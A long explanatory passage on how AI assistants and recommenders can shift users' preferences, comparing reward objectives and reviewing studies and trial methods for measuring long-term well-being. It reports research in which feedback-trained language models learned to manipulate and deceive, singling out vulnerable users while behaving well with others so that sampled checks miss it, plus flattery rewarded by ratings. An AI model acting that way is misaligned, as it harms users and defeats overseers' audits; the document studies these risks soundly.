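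Their main example is a man called Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Maya's case has the same structure with smaller numbers. Each evening the assistant can leave her alone or start a drama serial. Ordinary Maya values being left alone at 1 and having the serial started at −2. One episode hooks her. Hooked Maya values another episode at 5 and being left alone at −2. An evening without the serial turns her back into ordinary Maya.

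Leaving Maya alone for two evenings is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Playing the serial on both is worth −2 + 5 = 3, if we judge each evening by the preferences she has at the time. An assistant that maximises this total will hook her, even though she objects when it starts. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward and compare it with seven others. The table applies all eight to Maya, starting from her ordinary state.

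| Objective | Whose preferences judge the two evenings | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has on each evening | Serial on both (3 against 2) |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Serial on both (10 against 2) |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had each evening without the assistant | Leave her alone |
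| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has on each evening, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | Leave her alone |
| Myopic reward | Those she has tonight, ignoring later evenings | Leave her alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer declares correct | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of her, each of which must do at least as well as if the assistant did nothing | Leave her alone |

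The objectives that leave Maya alone look right when the alternative is getting her hooked on a serial, but they also forbid a nudge she would probably be glad of. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the assistant can now either leave her alone or nudge her to open her textbook. When she is tired, she values a nudge at −2. Once she has got into the material, she values another nudge at 5 and would be sorry not to get one. The sums are identical to those for the serial, so these objectives still leave her alone.

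Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. Her case is mathematically the same as Bob's, yet most people would judge the two differently, so no rule that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both. A fuller description might capture whatever makes the cases differ. Carroll and colleagues accept that theirs is incomplete, but think it would be very hard in practice to include everything relevant. Better data would not remove the difficulty, because the model already assumes that the designer knows the reward function of every version of the person and how the person moves between versions.

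The cautious objectives can also go wrong when the person has already changed. Suppose Maya is already hooked on the serial when the assistant learns her preferences. Under initial reward, the assistant plays the serial on both evenings, and if she broke free it would hook her again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Under natural shifts, it plays the serial on the first evening and leaves her alone on the second, because by then she would have got over it on her own. That is an improvement, but an assistant with this objective won't help anyone change for the better faster than they would have alone.

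Optimizing for initial reward can even push people away from the preferences that reward is based on. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that optimizes for his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became. Maya's assistant could do the same with nursing.

A common suggestion is to limit how far ahead the machine plans. With Maya's numbers, an assistant that considers one evening leaves her alone, and one that considers two hooks her. With Bob's numbers, changing him increases the total reward only if the machine plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the changed person's average reward is higher than anything the machine could achieve without the change, real-time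 reward favours the change whenever the machine plans far enough ahead. But a system that ignores later visits has no incentive to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer planning.

Carroll and colleagues think that companies already use some of these objectives without stating them. Training a recommender to maximise engagement over time resembles optimising real-time reward. Training a chatbot on ratings resembles optimising final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. This is one way training can produce the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a model update.

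### Whether systems shift tastes in practice

Simulations show that AI systems will exploit changes in people's preferences when they can. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared simulated recommenders trained with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences. They scored each one by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. One set of runs produced these scores.

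| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only current satisfaction would choose the recommender without the penalty, even though that recommender's suggestions had roughly zero value when judged by users' initial preferences.

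In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a recommender of political content with a standard trial-and-error learning method. The recommender consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, which made later recommendations matching their new views more likely to succeed.

The same thing can happen with chatbots. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated users' feedback, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

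These users were all simulated, and their preferences shifted because the researchers had designed them to. Field experiments have mostly found much smaller effects. The study that put Facebook and Instagram users on a roughly newest-first feed for three months in 2020, reported by Andrew Guess and colleagues in 2023, found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. Also in 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported that cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 Facebook users produced no detectable change in eight measures of their attitudes.

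Other experiments did find effects. *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper by Kanwal and Tran (2026), cites one in which Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 people's feeds. The emotions in their own posts shifted by a tiny amount, about one fewer positive word per thousand when they saw fewer positive posts. The paper also cites a study in which people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less polarised, though that study tested the whole platform and not only its ranking. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported that showing people on X more or fewer posts hostile to the other party for ten days shifted their feelings about that party by about 2 points out of 100.

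These experiments put a rough limit on how far a feed shifts adults' political views within a few weeks or months. They are weaker evidence about Maya, whose interest in a nursing course is probably easier to change than her party loyalty. An assistant also talks to her directly, knows why she is discouraged, and will be around for years. No field experiment has yet measured how this affects a person's goals. The simulations are therefore the best available evidence of the incentive, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

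### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for related harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal someone's real values, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the potential for each of these harms. Examples are conversations in which the chatbot confirms a delusion, judges whether someone's partner is a bad person, or writes every message in a courtship and specifies how many hours to wait before sending it.

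One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential for harm in the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two harms was rarer but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

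In a smaller share of conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened, with people adopting false beliefs and acting on them in 0.048 per cent and acting against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a message the chatbot had drafted, then come back to say that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs of harm to people's value judgements, but a person who has adopted a chatbot's moral views may never notice.

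Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's words or verdicts in ways they seemed to regret. Ratings were therefore low when people recognised the harm, but not when the conversation had changed their beliefs. The final-reward objective fails in the same way, because it relies on the judgement of a person the system has already changed.

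The study doesn't show that training on ratings makes this worse. When Sharma and colleagues repeatedly picked the best of up to 32 replies according to one of Anthropic's standard reward models, the rate of disempowering replies didn't change much. But the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose during 2025, especially from about June. The researchers can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or only the users who give ratings changed.

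The automatic classification also makes the counts uncertain. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". False alarms matter a lot because severe cases are so rare. The 0.076 per cent amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the classifiers wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes.

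Other limits make the count too low. The screening step lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret taking advice often don't return to say so. Sharma and colleagues describe the results as a broad picture, not a precise measurement. They saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether what anyone wanted had changed over months, which is the main question about Maya's assistant.

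### Tests of acceptable influence

Some influence is welcome, so an assistant needs a way to tell which. One test is whether the person agreed to the influence beforehand. This rules out the serial, and it allows the nudge if Maya asked for nudges on Sunday. But the test has the same faults as initial reward, because people can't always foresee what they will come to value, and their initial preferences may be bad for them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a client who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It would encourage those patterns even if he was about to question them.

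Another test is whether the person endorses the influence afterwards. This allows for changes nobody could have agreed to in advance, such as coming to love a subject. But Alice passes it, and so do the people who thanked a chatbot for confirming their delusions. Asking after a break from the assistant would help with some changes. In the serial example, one evening off is enough, because ordinary Maya would then object. A break would not make the test work for Alice, whose new view of fast food doesn't depend on the assistant.

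Transparency tests a method of influence by whether it would still work if Maya knew about it. "Your exam is in nine days" works just as well when she knows why the assistant mentioned it, while flattery is much less effective once she knows it is a tactic. This test detects deception, but an influence can be open and still unwelcome. Maya knows a cliffhanger is meant to make her continue, but she may not want it to. In a 2015 study, George Loewenstein and colleagues told people that the default options on a form about end-of-life care might influence them, and the defaults still influenced them nearly as much.

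The remaining test compares how the person changes with how they would have changed without the assistant. A company could estimate the average difference across its users by giving a random half a plainer assistant. If 40 per cent of those with the full assistant drop an educational goal within six months, against 30 per cent of those with the plainer one, the full assistant accounts for the extra 10 points. The company still wouldn't know whether Maya was one of the people affected, or whether dropping the goal was bad for them. How people would have changed anyway also isn't always a good standard, because an assistant that did nothing to alter the course of someone sliding into addiction would serve them poorly.

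Kanwal and Tran combine versions of several tests. They describe layers of preference, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, and they expect any heavily used system to affect all of them. In their view, an assistant should try to improve people's lives within five limits. It should not increase conflict between the layers, shift preferences too far from a chosen baseline, or make people's factual beliefs less accurate. People should endorse the result when they look back on it. When the assistant is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

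Kanwal and Tran limit how far an assistant may shift a person's preferences. Suppose Maya would study on 20 per cent of evenings every week without the assistant, and that with it she studies on 22, 24, 26 and 28 per cent over four weeks. The weekly gaps are 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. Kanwal and Tran require the sum of the gaps, here 20, to stay within a budget, and they also cap the gap in any one week. They present the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline, so it would also block a change spread over ten years if the gap exceeded the cap.

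Adding up the weekly gaps penalises lasting changes more than brief ones. If Maya's studying stayed 8 points higher for a year, that would use more than 400 points of the budget, while a craze that raised it by 50 points for one week would use 50. The effects of good teaching are meant to last, so they would exhaust the budget quickly. The sum also treats a rise in studying like an equal fall. A different baseline helps, and for education Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the assistant with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. Maya's assistant could then change her about as much as a tutor would. They leave the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the number of layers for later research, and acknowledge that each choice involves a judgement about which changes are improvements. Their proposal is valuable because a company adopting it would have to write those judgements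 down.

### Teachers and friends

Defenders of AI assistants can reply that parents, teachers and friends change what we want all the time, and we don't limit how much they may do so. Schools try to make children care about fairness, and health campaigns try to make smokers want to quit. If Maya's best friend had talked her into or out of nursing, few people would call that manipulation.

The reply is right that influence alone isn't the fault. A good teacher often makes people harder to satisfy. A music pupil learns to hear wrong notes that used to pass unnoticed, and may enjoy their own playing less for a year. But training a system on the pupil's satisfaction rewards it for avoiding that year. This difference comes from how we measure success, not from whether the influence is human. A private tutor paid by the hour has some reason to keep a pupil dependent, and a company could judge its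 AI assistant by the pupil's exam results.

A friend is also usually only one of the people Maya gets advice from. She can discuss what her friend says with her sister, and she knows her friend's history and motives. An assistant is there every evening, advises her in private, and may take the place of the people who would have disagreed with it. Sharma and colleagues estimate that in about a quarter of the conversations showing marked reliance on Claude, the person's other sources of support had collapsed. A company's assistant also talks to millions of people, so a slight bias towards telling them to take it easy would push them all the same way, while the different biases of a million friends would partly cancel out.

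Professions with similar power over people have rules about how to use it. As Sharma and colleagues note, a doctor controls both a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, so doctors receive ethical training and have a duty to respect the patient's own choices. Equivalent rules for an assistant would have to require a record that others can check. If Maya told her assistant to delete the nursing goal, it could first show her what she wrote on the Sunday she chose the course and everything it had said to her about the course since.

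## Measuring whether people are better off months later

A record that others can check would show how the assistant had treated Maya's goal, but not whether she was better off for using it. If she passes her exam in June, she might have passed without help. A high pass rate among the assistant's users wouldn't prove that it helped either, because people who sign up for help with studying are probably more motivated than most. To find out, someone has to compare people who have the assistant with similar people who don't.

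### Designing the trial

Researchers should publish their definition of success before anyone uses the assistant. If they measured 20 unrelated outcomes and the assistant affected none of them, there would still be a 64 per cent chance that at least one passed the usual statistical test, and they could report only that one.

Researchers need at least two measures to judge whether an AI assistant serves people's long-term interests. The first is whether people reach goals that someone else can check, such as passing an exam in June. People state these goals before they get the assistant, so it can't have talked them into easier ones. The second is well-being, which people report on standard questionnaires at the start and again months later. These measures will sometimes disagree, as when a student misses her goal of passing the exam because she dropped the course, but is happier for it. Researchers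 should report the two results separately, because combining them requires a judgment about what is good for her.

They should then assign the assistant at random, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including keenness. If the comparison group gets no assistant, the trial shows whether the assistant is worth having. If it gets the same assistant without access to personal data, the trial shows whether knowing the user helps, which is closer to what the companies claim.

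The researchers also have to follow everyone for months, including people who stop using the assistant, and count them in the group they started in. Losing people can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose half of each group ends up better off, and everyone in the comparison group answers the final survey. In the assistant group, everyone who is better off answers, but half of the others have lost interest and don't. Of those who answer, 67 per cent of the assistant group are then better off, compared with 50 per cent of the comparison group.

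Some studies lose more than half of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, of whom only 439 (37 per cent) answered again about a year later. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a month-long study of personalised AI fitness videos began with 31 people and ended with 15. Statisticians can correct for such losses, but only by assuming a model of why people leave.

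### How many people it takes

Well-being depends on health, money, family and much else, so even a very good assistant would probably have a small average effect on it. Suppose researchers want to detect a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If it is 2 points on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction, the gain is 0.2 points.

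With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to push it. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, researchers count a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of clearing that bar, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. So

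0.1 = 2.80 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.80² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The trial needs about 1,570 people in each group, or 3,140 altogether. A trial of roughly the same size would detect a rise in the exam pass rate from 50 to 55 per cent.

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many people. If a third of the assistant group never used it, the average gain would shrink from 0.1 to 0.067 and the trial would need about 3,500 people in each group. If only 37 per cent answered the final survey, it would have to start with about 4,200 in each. Measuring well-being beforehand reduces the number needed. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score roughly halves the original number, to about 800 in each group. All of these numbers are small for a company with millions of users.

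### What one person can find out

A trial like this estimates an average effect. If 55 in 100 people pass with the assistant and 50 in 100 pass without it, the assistant may have helped 5 and harmed nobody, or helped 15 and harmed 10. Maya can't tell whether it helped her, because she will sit the June exam either with the assistant or without it. Comparing this year with last year doesn't help much, since her shifts, her health and the syllabus may all have changed.

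She can test for effects that appear and fade quickly. She could put 12 slips marked "on" and 12 marked "off" in a bowl and draw one every Sunday to decide whether to use the assistant that week. After 24 weeks, she could compare how many evenings she studied in weeks with and without the assistant. Drawing slips prevents her from turning the assistant on only when she already feels motivated.

The comparison would still be crude. By the same reasoning as for the large trial, and treating Maya's evenings as independent, a 24-week comparison would reliably detect an effect only if the assistant nearly doubled her old rate of 1.4 study evenings a week. The assistant will also look less useful than it is if it draws up a good study plan in an "on" week and she follows it in the next "off" week. This method can't show whether the assistant helped her pass, or whether she will be glad in five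 years that she became a nurse, because neither outcome switches on and off with the assistant. If thousands of people did the same, however, researchers could estimate how much the effect on studying varies from person to person.

### Following a chatbot's advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether personal advice from a chatbot leaves people better off. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* describes their trial with 2,302 British adults, who each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine conditions. In eight, people spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, and the researchers varied whether they told the model to stress safety, whether they told it to suggest concrete steps, and whether they gave it the person's background and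 questionnaire answers. In the ninth, people talked to the model about a hobby. About 95 per cent of participants came back two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had discussed a hobby. Personal information raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice.

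The researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and sleep into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Scores like this usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so a lasting gain of 0.1 standard deviations over a chat about hobbies looks unlikely. People whose chatbot had their personal information scored 0.05 higher at the follow-up than those whose chatbot didn't, but no higher than the hobby group.

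The trial also shows why a comparison group matters. People who followed advice about their problems improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't, which a company could truthfully advertise. But the gap was larger in the hobby group, at 0.17. People who act on suggestions may simply be more motivated, or more inclined to tell researchers that things are going well.

The result is weaker evidence about an assistant that works for months. One 20-minute conversation probably wouldn't change anyone's well-being weeks later, however good the advice. Participants reported whether they had followed it, but nobody recorded their goals beforehand or checked whether their problems had gone away. Two or three weeks is also short for career advice, since someone who has just started applying for jobs may feel worse for a while. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial didn't measure how either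 kind of conversation compares with none.

### Weeks of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

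Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did socialising. Every participant had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change, as the researchers acknowledge. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial that avoids this problem by having a comparison group play word games.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or people who were becoming lonely may have talked more.

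Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those using voice were slightly less lonely than those using text. But matching people on time means the two groups are no longer similar, because voice led people to talk for longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for 6 minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while someone who spoke for 6 minutes was typical. A summary of the trial reports no main effects of the assigned conditions.

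In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how warm the chatbot was, whether the topics were emotional or political, and whether it could draw on earlier conversations. People noticed the memory, but neither memory nor warmth had a detectable effect on their emotional health, loneliness or social contact. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

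Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. In *Tailored to you*, they compared a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile from a survey, and one with neither. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about the same amount with or without personalisation. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the gain in the calculation above. They didn't measure general well-being or follow people after the fifth day.

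In all these trials, people talked to the chatbot on a schedule set by the researchers, whereas Muse and dots act between conversations. *GROW* (2026) describes a system more like them, a goal coach that connects to the user's calendar and sends email reminders, but its trial lasted only seven days, and the last three were optional. The randomised trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) gave some students a well-being app for a semester. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among those with the app. This is encouraging evidence for an app built to improve well-being, but it doesn't show that a general assistant can work out what would improve a particular user's life and then do it.

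### Paying people to leave Facebook

Long-term users are harder to study because they have already chosen the product. Researchers can pay a random group of them to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with Facebook in the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections.

Economists often measure what a free service is worth to people by asking how much they would need to be paid to give it up. The typical participant wanted about $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks, which suggests they valued it a good deal. But those who left reported higher well-being than those who stayed, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends. They also knew less about the news and became less polarised. After the four weeks, they used Facebook much less than the comparison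 group and put a lower price on it.

Participants were worse off without Facebook according to the money measure but better off according to the well-being measure. Allcott and colleagues say this suggests that the money measure may overstate Facebook's benefit. People may have expected to miss Facebook more than they did, in which case the lower price they named afterwards for giving it up was better informed. Or the month away may have weakened a habit, so that they wanted Facebook less without having learned anything about its value. The well-being questions may also leave out things people care about, such as being well informed. The experiment can't settle which measure to believe, because that depends on how one defines a person's interests.

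Similarly, Maya might refuse $100 to give up her assistant for a month, yet feel better without it. A company could test this by asking users how much money they would want to switch their assistants off for four weeks, paying a random group to do it, and comparing the amounts they asked for with how they felt. But the result would partly reflect the inconvenience of losing access to the assistant's records.

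### Short-term stand-ins

Nobody will know for years whether nursing suited Maya. Researchers in other fields face similar delays and use surrogates, short-term measures that stand in for a later outcome. In cancer trials, for example, tumour size can stand in for survival.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measures into one prediction. They use older data containing both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome to learn how the measures predict the outcome. In a new trial, they collect only the short-term measures, predict each person's long-term outcome, and compare the two groups' average predictions. When they applied this to a job-training programme in California, employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35 per cent smaller than those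 from waiting the full nine years, because the prediction leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the training.

For Maya's course, suppose that in older data 70 per cent of students who studied at least three evenings a week went on to qualify, compared with 20 per cent of the others. In a new trial, 50 per cent of people with the assistant reach three evenings, and 30 per cent of people without it do. The predicted shares who will qualify are

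with the assistant: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45 per cent

without it: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35 per cent

so the assistant seems to add 10 points.

The main assumption, as Athey and colleagues state it, is that once we know the short-term measures, knowing who got the treatment does not improve our prediction of the long-term outcome. An evening of study with the assistant must therefore predict the same chance of qualifying as an evening without it. This assumption fails if the assistant fills Maya's evenings by doing the exercises for her. If only 50 per cent of the assistant's three-evening students qualify, the true share is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 35 per cent, and the gain disappears. The prediction also fails if determined people both study more and qualify more, because an assistant that gets less determined people to study more doesn't make them more determined. The older data must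 also still apply, which they may not if the exam has become harder.

Companies make this worse when they train an assistant to raise the surrogate, because training also rewards methods that raise it without improving the final outcome. Ratings given straight after a conversation are a tempting surrogate, but they may measure effects that don't last. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people initially rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt happier just after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal about the same topics. In the advice trial, a similar boost from talking about hobbies had disappeared within three weeks.

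A surrogate can even favour the option that leaves people worse off. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none, for three weeks. After each conversation, people with the flattering chatbot felt better understood and found the advice more helpful than people with the neutral one. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives over the three weeks, 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. When 500 other people tried all three chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. A company guided by ratings or by users' choices would have picked the version that left people less satisfied with their friends and families. The researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory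 measure, so the result needs to be confirmed in another trial.

Athey and colleagues suggest testing a surrogate against outcomes that researchers have already observed. A company could predict people's one-year results from their first three months, then wait and compare the predictions with the actual results. If they matched, the company could trust its five-year predictions somewhat more, but the test couldn't reveal a harm that appears only in the third year. Completed trials also supply data for later predictions, but that data will come from an older assistant than the one the company is selling by then.
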